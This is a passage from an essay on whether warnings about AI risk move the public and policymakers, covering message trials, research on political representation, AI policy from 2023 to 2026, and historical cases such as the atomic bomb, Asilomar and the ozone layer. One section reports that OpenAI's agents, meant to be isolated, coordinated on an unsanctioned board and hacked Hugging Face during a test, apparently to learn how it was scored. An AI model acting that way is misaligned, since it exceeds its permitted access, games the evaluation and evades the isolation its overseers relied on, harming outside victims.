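The trial shows most clearly that concern differs from willingness to act. People tend to mention job losses before other harms, but reading about them was only moderately effective at making people willing to act. The reason may be one that Trippenbach and colleagues found in focus groups, where people cared deeply about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain. This could explain why jobs came first when Americans chose between messages but did less well when Social Change Lab asked Britons about acting, though the explanation is uncertain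 because the two countries also differ.

Social Change Lab also found that reading about AI in warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. People may find it easier to fear an outcome when they can see how it would happen. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, but it may not have caused it. The trial did not randomize who was made angry, and people who are already politically active may get angry more readily.

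*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that events outside the trial match its results. About 300 people came to PauseAI's biggest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition against a data centre in one small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is not quite fair, because signing a petition is much easier than travelling to a protest. The townspeople also opposed a specific project that their local officials could block, which may explain their success as much as the kind of harm they warned about.

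Some people say they have changed their own behaviour in response to warnings of extinction. In September 2026, after Hubinger and other insiders had spoken out, Opinium polled British adults about AI. Almost one in four said the warnings had made them use AI less or stop, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. About a third of those aged 18 to 34 said the same of recent coverage. Nobody checked whether they had. If they had, this would be the kind of action mattnewport expected, closer to unplugging a phone charger than to pressing for a law. In the same poll, 37 per cent wanted to pause development of the most powerful systems until there were stronger safeguards, and another 18 per cent wanted to stop development altogether. A single poll cannot show how many people already held these views before the warnings.

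### How long the effects last

The Harvard survey ended with the event, so nobody knows whether the newcomers still gave the higher estimates a week later. The best evidence about lasting effects comes from warnings about other dangers. *Lights, Camera… Action?* (Rachel Howell, 2011) followed British cinema audiences who saw *The Age of Stupid*, a film about a world ruined by climate change. Immediately afterwards, viewers were more concerned, more motivated to act and more confident that they could make a difference. These effects had gone after 10 to 14 weeks, although some viewers reported changing their behaviour. Like the Harvard audience, the filmgoers had been unusually worried before they arrived.

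A single message can have a lasting effect when it leads to something people do only once or twice. The Czech message about doctors' trust in vaccines still made a difference nine months later, partly because nobody can undo a vaccination. A campaigner may therefore achieve more by asking an audience to write to a legislator that evening than by hoping they will stay alarmed until the next election.

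### What the results mean for going to the public

Three of these results favour a public campaign. Newcomers at Harvard readily shifted their views after hearing the argument in person. Hoes and Gilardi found no sign that fear of catastrophe makes people care less about present harms, so campaigners can raise both. The people in Engagious' focus groups supported safety rules before they believed in the worst dangers, so a campaign can build support for rules without first convincing people of those dangers.

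That last result also weakens the case for spending much effort on convincing people that extinction is likely. If most people already support the rules, convincing more of them may add little unless it makes them care enough to press for those rules. The tests of action give little reason to expect this. Extinction came last in both the American and the British study, which used different methods. A campaign that needs many people to press politicians would probably do better to focus on a nearby harm or a real incident.

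However, these studies measure averages, so they would miss a message that has no effect on most readers but persuades a few to work on the problem for years. The results also don't apply to officials. ControlAI may have done well with British politicians partly because a legislator who becomes worried has an obvious next step. An experiment could test this by giving ordinary people the same warning with and without a specific request, then counting how many in each group had done the requested action months later.

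## Whether public opinion or expert advice changes policy

Campaigners who convince voters or scientists still need governments to act. Political scientists have studied how far public opinion and expert advice change policy, mostly on familiar subjects such as taxes and health care. AI policy since 2023 is a brief and imperfect test case for an unusual risk.

### Whose preferences become law

The political scientist Martin Gilens collected survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about 1,779 possible changes in US national policy. For each one, he estimated support among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income, then checked whether the change happened within four years. He also recorded the positions of 43 prominent interest groups. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Benjamin Page used these data to estimate the separate influence of three groups. On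 a scale where zero means no influence, affluent citizens (the 90th percentile) scored 0.76, interest groups 0.56 and average citizens (the 50th percentile) 0.03.

Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence" on policy. On their account, average citizens often get what they want, but only because richer people want it too. If that is right, persuading millions of ordinary voters about AI would change little or nothing unless the campaign also won over richer people or an organised group.

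The affluent and the middle class nearly always agree, which makes it hard to tell whose views policy follows. *When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, counted how often each group got its way when they disagreed. Majorities of the two groups took opposite sides on only 185 policies, according to Reason's *No, the U.S. Is Not an Oligarchy*. The affluent won 53 per cent of those disputes and the middle class 47 per cent, a gap that could easily be chance. Enns's *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* found that even where the groups differed, policy ended up about where it would have if politicians had followed the middle class and ignored the affluent.

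Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, has since found a fault in a method that Gilens used to support the conclusion. Gilens looked separately at policies on which richer and poorer people differed by more than 10 percentage points. This can hide the influence of the poor, as these invented figures show.

| Kind of policy | Support among the poor | Chance of becoming law |
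|---|---|---|
| The affluent like it more | 20% | 35% |
| The affluent like it more | 50% | 45% |
| The poor like it more | 50% | 25% |
| The poor like it more | 80% | 35% |

Within each kind of policy, 30 more points of support among the poor raise the chance of success by 10 points. But combining the two kinds gives an average chance of 35 per cent at 20, 50 and 80 per cent support, so the poor appear to have no influence. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Enns found the same pattern in Gilens's data and in other studies that had made policy look unresponsive to women.

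Correcting the fault does not show which group has influence, because the groups' preferences are too similar to separate their effects. Enns therefore compared the public as a whole with interest groups. The estimated influence was 3.11 for the public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups, on a different scale from the 2014 figures. The difference between the public and business groups could be due to chance, and Enns accepts that this may not be the true model. Still, a public campaign has much better prospects under these estimates than under the 2014 result.

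In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires …”?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman suggested to Enns that rich people still seem to rule. Enns replied that these data cannot show whether they do. A family at the 90th percentile had an income of just over $155,000 in 2022, about what two schoolteachers might earn in Bakersfield, California. The investors and executives with the most to lose from AI regulation are far richer, so neither the original study nor the criticism measures their influence.

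### How much voters care about AI

Public opinion seems to affect policy more when an issue is salient, meaning that people consider it important compared with other issues. In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, Page and Shapiro (1983) compared American opinion and policy from 1935 to 1979. They found that the two often changed together, especially after large, lasting shifts of opinion on salient issues, and that opinion appeared to affect policy more than policy affected opinion.

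Salience makes public opinion more likely to change policy but doesn't guarantee it. Lax and Phillips (2012) found that American states often lacked policies most of their residents wanted, though less often on salient issues. *Democratic deficit on salient issues* confirmed with newer data that the mismatch persists.

Salience also affects what politicians discuss. *Who Leads?* reports that as more Americans named a subject such as health or foreign trade as the country's most important problem, Congress devoted a larger share of its hearings to it. The influence may partly run the other way, since hearings put a subject in the news.

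AI does not appear to be near the top of American voters' priorities. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), a Gallup report from just before the midterm elections, found that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran ranked highest. In a 2025 Gallup survey, about a third of Americans named politics and government as the country's top issue (AP, *Americans are exceptionally anxious about their political system, new Gallup polling shows*, 2026). In April 2026, 73 per cent called the cost of health care a very big problem and 66 per cent said the same of inflation (Pew Research Center, *Appendix*, 2026). AI is not among the 13 problems Pew tracks over time in that appendix, so the figures show widespread concern about other problems but not where AI would rank.

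Worry about jobs may make AI a salient issue for the public. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27 per cent of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who call unemployment a very big problem rose from 25 to 36 per cent between February 2025 and April 2026. However, people also have other reasons to worry about unemployment, and those who fear losing their jobs to AI may want retraining or benefits rather than a limit on superintelligence.

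### Why a majority in favour may get little

People sound much more demanding when pollsters ask them directly about AI. Transformer reports that 72 per cent of people surveyed in Britain told the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent in its 2023 survey. An NBC News poll found that American voters viewed AI less favourably, on balance, than they viewed ICE, the immigration enforcement agency.

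A politician can ignore public opinion on an issue if nobody will change their vote over it. A voter who wants strict AI rules but cares more about grocery prices will still choose a candidate based on grocery prices. By contrast, companies that expect a rule to cost them billions will pay people to follow every amendment.

Agreement that there should be regulation also hides disagreement about what it should contain. In 2024, a YouGov poll for a group that supported SB 1047, the Californian AI safety bill, found nearly four in five American voters in favour. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, reported support from fewer than a third of respondents in a poll that same year. Most people had probably thought little about the bill, so they relied on the description in the question. A legislator who saw both polls could reasonably conclude that opinion was not yet settled.

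Committees, courts and vetoes can block a policy even when a clear majority supports it. Gilens and Page found that when 80 per cent of Americans wanted a policy change, they got it only about 43 per cent of the time. This especially hinders people who want new restrictions on AI, because development continues unless the government acts.

### When governments take experts' advice

Experiments suggest that officials listen to evidence. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) report an experiment with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Telling mayors about research on reminder letters to taxpayers, a simple and effective measure, made them 10 percentage points more likely to introduce the letters. In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, Lee (2021) showed American local and state policymakers established findings on three disputed policies, and they moved towards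 the evidence whether or not it suited their party. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues reproduced Lee's analysis almost perfectly in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes a newer experiment with American local officials, which also found that strong evidence can shift attitudes.

Of these studies, only the Brazilian one shows a change in actual policy. That policy was a reminder letter, which costs little and threatens no industry, unlike restrictions on a profitable technology.

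The Covid pandemic was a harder test, because the advice was expensive and unpopular. *When do decision makers listen (less) to experts?* (Eichenberger, Varone and colleagues, 2023) followed 186 recommendations from the Swiss government's scientific task force. By the end of June 2021 the government had carried out 35 per cent fully and 21 per cent partly, and had ignored or rejected the other 44 per cent. The first two shares may overstate the scientists' influence, since the government might have taken some of the measures anyway.

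Hospital admissions affected how readily the Swiss government followed its Covid task force's advice, but much more in spring 2020 than later. At first the task force reported directly to the government's crisis unit. From June its advice had to pass through the health office, the government had to consult the cantons, and parties and interest groups increasingly challenged the scientists. Eichenberger and colleagues argue that a worsening problem makes governments follow experts mainly when those experts have direct access and few rivals. Experts on AI have many rivals, including those who work at AI companies.

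Governments can also choose advisers who suit them. *Bespoke science* (2025) argues that many governments set up new Covid committees, instead of relying on permanent ones, because the new ones were easier to control. So even if a campaigner persuades most experts in a field, a minister may appoint one who wasn't persuaded.

In the United States, the two parties seldom use the same research. Ruiz-Branch reports in *Policy decisions affected by party affiliation, views about science* that Democrats in congressional committees cite scientific work almost twice as often as Republicans, and that the gap between the two sides' think tanks is fivefold. Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, found that only 6.7 per cent of the papers they studied had been cited by both sides, compared with an expected 14.1 per cent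 if party made no difference. In computer science, the rate was only 20 to 25 per cent of the expected level. The papers that both sides cited tended to be older and unusually prominent, which is a disadvantage for a young field whose evidence changes every few months.

### What happened to AI policy from 2023 to 2026

The British government announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. No large public campaign had asked for one, and Transformer credits people working inside government with its creation. The institute hired well-known researchers from the leading companies, and other countries copied it. It survived a change of government in 2024, was renamed the AI Security Institute, and was still publishing tests of the latest models in December 2026. It may have lasted partly because it began without the power to block a model, so companies had little reason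 to fight it.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set up a transparency regime for AI companies, again with help from insiders. In a Pew survey that August, 52 per cent of Americans had said they were more concerned than excited about AI. But President Trump cancelled the order in January 2025. Presidents can issue and cancel executive orders quickly because neither step needs a vote in Congress.

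The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Safety advocates in regulatory bodies supported the transparency rules and the requirements for "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The law passed in 2024 included both. Europeans broadly favoured oversight, and 84 per cent said in a 2025 Eurobarometer survey that AI at work needed careful management. That July, the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in applying the law. In November the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses by up to 16 months. Lobbying is a plausible reason, but the Commission also pointed out that the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

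State senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 with the backing of AI safety groups. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Newsom then asked academics for advice, and a year later he signed SB 53, a milder Wiener bill that drew on their report. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Of all these measures, SB 53 is the clearest evidence that expert advice shaped a law. But Newsom had chosen the experts, and safety groups had spent two years working to ensure there was a bill that the advice could improve.

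In June 2026 President Trump, who had cancelled Biden's order, issued his own, calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before their release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two strongest models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the outcome as a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The conservatives and liberals in Engagious' focus groups that summer liked the idea of government testing. It is hard to say who persuaded the administration, because as of early November it was refusing to release information about the framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on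 AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026).

People outside government had more influence on the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of September 2026. Yudkowsky and Soares met Sanders at MIRI's offices in February, Transformer reported, and ControlAI's supporters have been writing to Congress about the danger. The bill goes further than most Americans, who wanted to slow AI down but not stop it, according to the CBS News poll that month. The bill has not become law. In November its co-sponsor, Greg Casar, said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026).

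On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and incident reporting. ControlAI had by then spent nearly two years briefing British politicians, and a parliamentary committee had asked for an AI bill in September. Over half the adults in Opinium's September poll wanted to pause or stop development of the most powerful systems. Burnham's call was compatible with this pressure, but it was less than the committee or much of the public wanted. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) that Burnham had indicated international principles should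 come before a British law. It is too early to know whether anything will come of the plan.

The measures that took effect mostly came from people with access to officials, and none followed a mass campaign. But these insiders had a head start of several years, so their success is weaker evidence for their approach than it seems. The record also suggests that a measure's form matters as much to its survival as who supports it. Insiders helped to win both the Biden order and the AI Act, but one president could revoke the order in a day, while the Commission needed other European institutions to agree even to a delay.

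### The industry's money

Companies have far more access to officials than campaigners do, and they can spend money on elections too. By spring 2026, the political network Leading the Future had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer. It says it will support candidates who favour its AI agenda and oppose those who do not. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law and was running for Congress.

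Such spending can influence politicians it does not target. A legislator who sees a colleague facing millions of dollars in hostile advertising may decide to avoid AI policy, particularly if few voters would reward a position on it. Outsiders cannot easily measure this effect because there is no record of bills that legislators decide not to introduce.

Well-funded lobbying sometimes fails. In 2025, several technology companies supported a proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. State officials from both parties, child safety groups and musicians objected, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. The objectors were already organised and were defending laws on subjects their members cared about, such as children and copyright. The industry is also divided. Anthropic supported SB 53, and in 2026 gave $20 million to a political group that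 favours AI safeguards.

### Whether events did more than persuasion

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Much of the pressure on governments and companies predated the incident, so it doesn't account for everything they did afterwards.

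| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Sanders meets Yudkowsky and Soares |
| May | ControlAI's statement reaches 125 British and devolved parliamentarians |
| June | Trump's order on access to models; Anthropic has to withdraw two models |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 28 July | More than 1,100 AI company employees ask for tools to pace development |
| September | Sanders and Casar introduce their bill; Amodei calls for a slowdown |
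| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |
| 30 November | Burnham calls for an international agreement |

The break-in cannot explain Trump's order, which came first. It also cannot explain why Sanders became interested in superintelligence or why so many British politicians had signed ControlAI's statement. It could have affected the timing or strength of what Sanders, Amodei and Burnham did later, but the dates alone do not show that it did.

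California's lawsuit is directly connected to the incident. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (November 2026). The break-in gave the state's lawyers a specific event and a victim, which no forecast of catastrophe could have provided. Engagious' focus groups provide weaker evidence that the break-in also made warnings more believable to voters.

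Most people in those groups had not heard of the break-in until Engagious told them. So even a dramatic incident may do little to change public opinion unless someone explains it. It also helps to have a proposal ready when officials ask what to do. The Swiss task force had the most influence when hospital admissions were rising and it could speak directly to the people in charge. If AI policy works the same way, persuasion before an incident and the incident itself each make the other more effective, so a policy change can't be credited to only one of them.

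## What happened in earlier technological warnings

AI policy since 2023 is too recent to show how a warning turns out in the long run. Older warnings about the atomic bomb, genetic engineering, the ozone layer, the climate after a nuclear war, and nanotechnology have had decades to prove right or wrong. The people who gave them began with different audiences.

### Einstein's letter and the atomic bomb

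Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt is the most famous example of the inside game, but it probably achieved less than its fame suggests.

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933. In this reaction, one neutron makes an atom release more neutrons, which do the same to other atoms. Szilard did not know of any process that worked this way. He applied for a patent in 1934 and asked the British authorities to keep it secret. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Szilard did this mainly to get the authorities interested, but they were not. Wellerstein thinks that people who saw Szilard as "kind of a crank" at the time may have been right, because no experiment supported his speculations.

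The discovery of fission, the splitting of the uranium atom, at the end of 1938 supplied the process needed for a chain reaction. Szilard told other physicists what he feared. Enrico Fermi first responded "Nuts!", meaning that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Isidor Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if people may die of it, and Fermi reconsidered, according to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

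Szilard then persuaded American, British and Danish physicists not to publish on chain reactions, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused. Joliot-Curie's results prompted several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a study of Szilard by Katja Grace. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) recounts that on 29 April 1939 the *New York Times* discussed the possibility of large fission explosions and German officials held a secret meeting on fission. *Nuclear Fission* (1986) describes the prospect of a bomb as common knowledge in 1939. Specialists and newspaper readers had therefore heard of the danger before anyone warned President Roosevelt.

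Szilard originally planned to stop Belgium from selling Congolese uranium to Germany, and he visited Einstein because Einstein knew the Belgian queen. Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of Roosevelt, suggested writing to the president as well. The letter Einstein (1939) signed, *Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR, 8/2/39*, was cautious. It said that a chain reaction was almost certainly achievable soon, but called the bombs "much less certain" and warned that they might be too heavy for aircraft. It asked Roosevelt to appoint someone he trusted to keep officials in touch with the physicists, secure uranium ore and find money for experiments.

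Sachs insisted on delivering the message himself because he thought no scientist could sell it to Roosevelt. He met Roosevelt in October, after war had broken out in Europe, and gave his own summary of the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017). Roosevelt was noncommittal at first and worried about the money, but agreed over breakfast the next day, according to OSTI's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*. Roosevelt then set up a small committee on uranium.

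Historians disagree about how much the letter mattered. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History calls it vital. Wellerstein doubts that the bomb would have come any later without it. He points out that the committee only paid for experiments, and that some other part of the government would probably have created a similar committee. By 1941 the Americans had concluded that a bomb was probably too difficult to build during the war.

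British scientists changed American officials' minds about the atomic bomb. In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, wrote a private memorandum explaining how a bomb could work. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (2025) describes it as the first technical account of nuclear weapons to reach senior officials in Britain or the United States. It led to a British committee, which reported in July 1941 that a bomb could be ready in about two years. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the report contained specific plans from scientists whom the Americans respected.

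The head of the American committee filed the report without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian working on the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied. He convinced the physicist Ernest Lawrence and others, who pressed the case in Washington. Ord finds that the United States spent more than 100 times as much in the three years after the government fully committed as in the three years before. A detailed plan and Oliphant's persistence seem to have achieved more than Einstein's signature, though the signature may have helped to start the first experiments.

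The warning was right that a bomb was possible, but Germany never came close to building one. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing if he had known this. Ord thinks racing Germany was reasonable given what people knew at the time, although signs of the American work slightly accelerated the German programme.

The same scientists had much less success when they asked for restraint. In 1944 Niels Bohr persuaded Roosevelt that the Allies should tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, but Churchill rejected the idea. According to CERN Courier, Einstein wrote to Roosevelt again, asking him to see Szilard about the long-term dangers of using the bomb. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition against dropping it on Japan without first giving the country an informed chance to surrender. The petition never reached President Truman, and the general in charge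 of the project dismissed many of its signers.

Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, reviews a study of these failures and accepts that people who want influence need to understand the institutions they deal with, but is less convinced by the study's stronger claim that only the decision-maker can reliably affect the decision. A simpler explanation for the difference between 1939 and 1945 is also available, since the physicists first offered a government a weapon and later asked it not to use one.

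### Recombinant DNA, from Asilomar to Cambridge

Biologists first warned one another about the risks of recombinant DNA research, which joins genes from different organisms, often inside bacteria that then copy them. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg lectured at a summer school in Sicily on combining DNA from a monkey tumour virus with DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. About 80 people stayed up until midnight discussing the hazards, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. One fear was that altered bacteria of a kind that lives in the human gut might escape and spread cancer genes or antibiotic resistance.

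*A Controversy On Tape* reports that the discussion stayed among scientists until 1973, when those at a research conference decided to make their concerns public. In July 1974 Berg and other leading researchers published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that introduced genes from animal viruses. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

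TIME's *Doomsday* compared Berg's appeal to the physicists' attempt at secrecy in 1939. Berg's appeal worked better, perhaps because it was temporary, it came from people who would have to stop their own experiments, and nobody feared that an enemy would continue the work.

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA research. They agreed to resume most of it, with stricter safety rules for experiments they judged more dangerous. Some journalists and lawyers attended, but the meeting took place largely behind closed doors, according to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* (Brandt, 2025).

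Brandt also argues that Asilomar narrowed an older public debate to laboratory safety. In the 1950s and 1960s, the geneticist Hermann Muller and other scientists had publicly imagined cloning outstanding people and improving human heredity. Critics in West Germany compared these ideas to Nazi eugenics. When members of the public raised such possibilities again in the late 1970s, molecular biologists dismissed them as speculation. Experts who discuss a technology first can therefore influence which dangers count as serious and how likely people think those dangers are.

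The public entered the debate in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for the riskier experiments. Some of its biologists objected, and a local newspaper reported the dispute. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who loathed Harvard, called hearings for 23 June and 7 July 1976. He warned that something like Frankenstein's monster might crawl out of the laboratory, according to Cambridge Day (2026). In a recording on MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*, he tells Harvard's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room were laypeople.

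The scientists struggled to reassure their audience. When councillors asked whether the risk was zero, they talked about probabilities, which made a poor impression. The scientists also agreed to pause their experiments while the city looked into the matter. Bob Neer, who later helped write local rules for companies, told Cambridge Day that residents took this as an admission that the work was dangerous. The biologist Jonathan King, who wanted stricter rules, said at the hearing that he would least trust scientists who claimed there was no danger. GBH News' *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) reports that he still thinks his opponents played down the risks because they had a stake in the research.

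The Cambridge city council voted 5–4 for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and later extended it by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. It also asked for a review board. The city manager wrote to the council explaining why he had not appointed scientists to the board (City of Cambridge, 1976). Scientists disagreed about the hazards, and he thought it would be extremely hard to find knowledgeable ones without preconceived views. He also rejected a mixed panel of supporters, opponents and neutral members, because he expected the two sides to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members.

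He chose local residents instead, including a nun who worked at a hospital, a structural engineer and an infectious disease doctor. None of them did biological research. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, much as a jury would. In December they unanimously recommended allowing the research under the new federal guidelines, with some extra safeguards. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that the council adopted their proposals in February 1977 after rejecting Vellucci's amendment for a total ban. Vellucci then voted for the ordinance, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*.

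Bringing in the public delayed the work by about half a year but did not stop it. It also made the rules somewhat stricter. Importantly, the ordinance covered privately funded research, which the federal guidelines did not. David Clem, a councillor at the time, told GBH News that setting up a process took the issue away from grandstanding politicians.

Clem and the Nobel laureate Phillip Sharp also credit the hearings with making Cambridge a centre of biotechnology, because companies knew what the rules were. Both men profited from the industry, Clem as a property developer and Sharp as a co-founder of the drug company Biogen. Clear rules probably helped, but companies also wanted to be near Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Eight other cities and two states also passed laws on DNA research.

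Recombinant DNA research has caused no known public health crisis, and the American government relaxed its guidelines in stages from 1979. The original fears now look exaggerated, but as with the year 2000 computer problem, the absence of a disaster does not by itself show whether the precautions were necessary. Berg and his colleagues had asked for time to find out how dangerous the experiments were, which was reasonable whatever the answer.

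### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, published a short paper in *Nature* about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Manufacturers used these gases in spray cans and refrigerators because they hardly react with anything. For the same reason, CFCs survive long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine (Cl) then attacks ozone (O₃), which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet light:

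Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Each cycle destroys one ozone molecule and leaves the chlorine atom free to start again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands.

The paper drew little public attention until September, when Molina and Rowland presented their work at a meeting of the American Chemical Society and called for an end to CFC emissions. They had published in a journal but did not wait for other chemists to agree. Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss caused by CFCs. Chemical companies, led by DuPont, disputed the theory and wanted more research before any restrictions.

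Many consumers stopped buying spray cans. In June 1975 Oregon passed the first state ban on aerosols containing CFCs, and the manufacturer S. C. Johnson announced that it would stop using them. A National Academy of Sciences committee supported the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer in 1976 but suggested waiting up to two years before regulating. From 1978 the federal government banned CFCs in most spray cans. Shoppers could help by buying a roll-on deodorant, a cheap and effective action of the kind mattnewport could not think of for AI.

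The science remained unsettled for years. The academy estimated in 1979 that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone layer. In 1982 it lowered the estimate to between 5 and 9 per cent, and in 1984 to between 2 and 4 per cent. Other uses of CFCs kept growing. Governments signed a convention in Vienna in March 1985, but it committed them to little beyond research and cooperation.

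In May 1985, British scientists reported that the ozone over their Antarctic station in spring had fallen by about 40 per cent. No model had predicted this. Satellite maps, which anyone could understand, then showed a hole larger than the United States. Robert Watson of NASA helped replace conflicting national scientific assessments with an international one. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs. Scientists were still flying research aircraft into the hole to establish its cause, and they did not announce strong evidence that chlorine from CFCs was responsible until after the signing. In 1988 DuPont agreed to stop making CFCs, and governments later strengthened the treaty to require a complete phase-out. Every member of the United Nations has ratified it.

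Molina and Rowland were right about the chemistry, for which they shared a Nobel Prize in 1995, although the worst damage appeared where they had not expected it. Their success partly supports going to the public before experts agree. Public concern led to the removal of CFCs from American spray cans within four years of their warning, but the worldwide treaty took 13 years. It followed a visible hole in the ozone layer, a joint scientific assessment and the prospect of substitutes that the same companies could sell.

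### Nuclear winter

Carl Sagan, one of the best-known scientists in America and the presenter of the television series *Cosmos*, brought the warning about nuclear winter to the public. In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke from the fires of a nuclear war could block much of the sunlight. Richard Turco, Sagan and three colleagues then estimated how far temperatures would fall. Sagan announced their results on 30 October 1983 in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine with a circulation of over 20 million. *Science* published the paper on 23 December.

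About 100 other scientists had already discussed the work at a private meeting in April. But most specialists could not examine the calculations until nearly two months after *Parade*'s readers saw the conclusion. By then, Sagan was already using it to argue for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals.

The paper's main scenario was a war with explosions totalling 5,000 megatons, after which inland temperatures would fall to between −15 and −25 °C. Its model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air over land, leaving out the stored heat that the oceans would release and the winds that would carry it ashore. The paper acknowledged that the oceans would make the cooling less severe, at least near coasts.

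In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published results from a three-dimensional model that included these effects. They found much less cooling and suggested that "nuclear fall" was a better name than "nuclear winter", though they still expected serious harm to agriculture. Kerry Emanuel, a meteorologist at MIT, wrote in *Nature* that nuclear winter research had become notorious for its lack of scientific integrity.

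Sagan damaged his case in 1991, when he warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might disrupt the climate across much of Asia. The smoke stayed too low to do so, and he later admitted the mistake. The fires were not a full test of nuclear winter, because burning cities might send smoke much higher, but critics could point to his failed public prediction.

The effect of nuclear winter research on policy is hard to establish. The Reagan administration said that the findings supported what it was already doing to prevent war. Mikhail Gorbachev recalled in 2000 that the research had been "a great stimulus" to Soviet leaders to act. But this is a politician's memory of events long past, and the Soviet Union also had strong economic reasons to seek arms control.

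Later research has revived the nuclear winter theory without settling it. In 2007 the climatologist Alan Robock and colleagues used a modern climate model and found that sunlight would heat the smoke and lift it higher, so the cooling could last for years. A 2022 study estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could cause more than five billion deaths from hunger. But in 2018 researchers at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos calculated that a war between India and Pakistan would send far less smoke into the stratosphere than Robock's group had assumed. The main uncertainty is how much would burn and how high the smoke would rise, which experiments cannot fully test.

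### Nanotechnology

Eric Drexler, an American engineer, published a short paper on molecular engineering in a scientific journal in 1981, but most people learned of his ideas from his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. It described "assemblers", tiny machines that would build objects by joining molecules together. They could make almost anything cheaply, including copies of themselves. Drexler warned that runaway copies might consume the living world and turn it into "grey goo". Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer but not a chemist, wrote the foreword.

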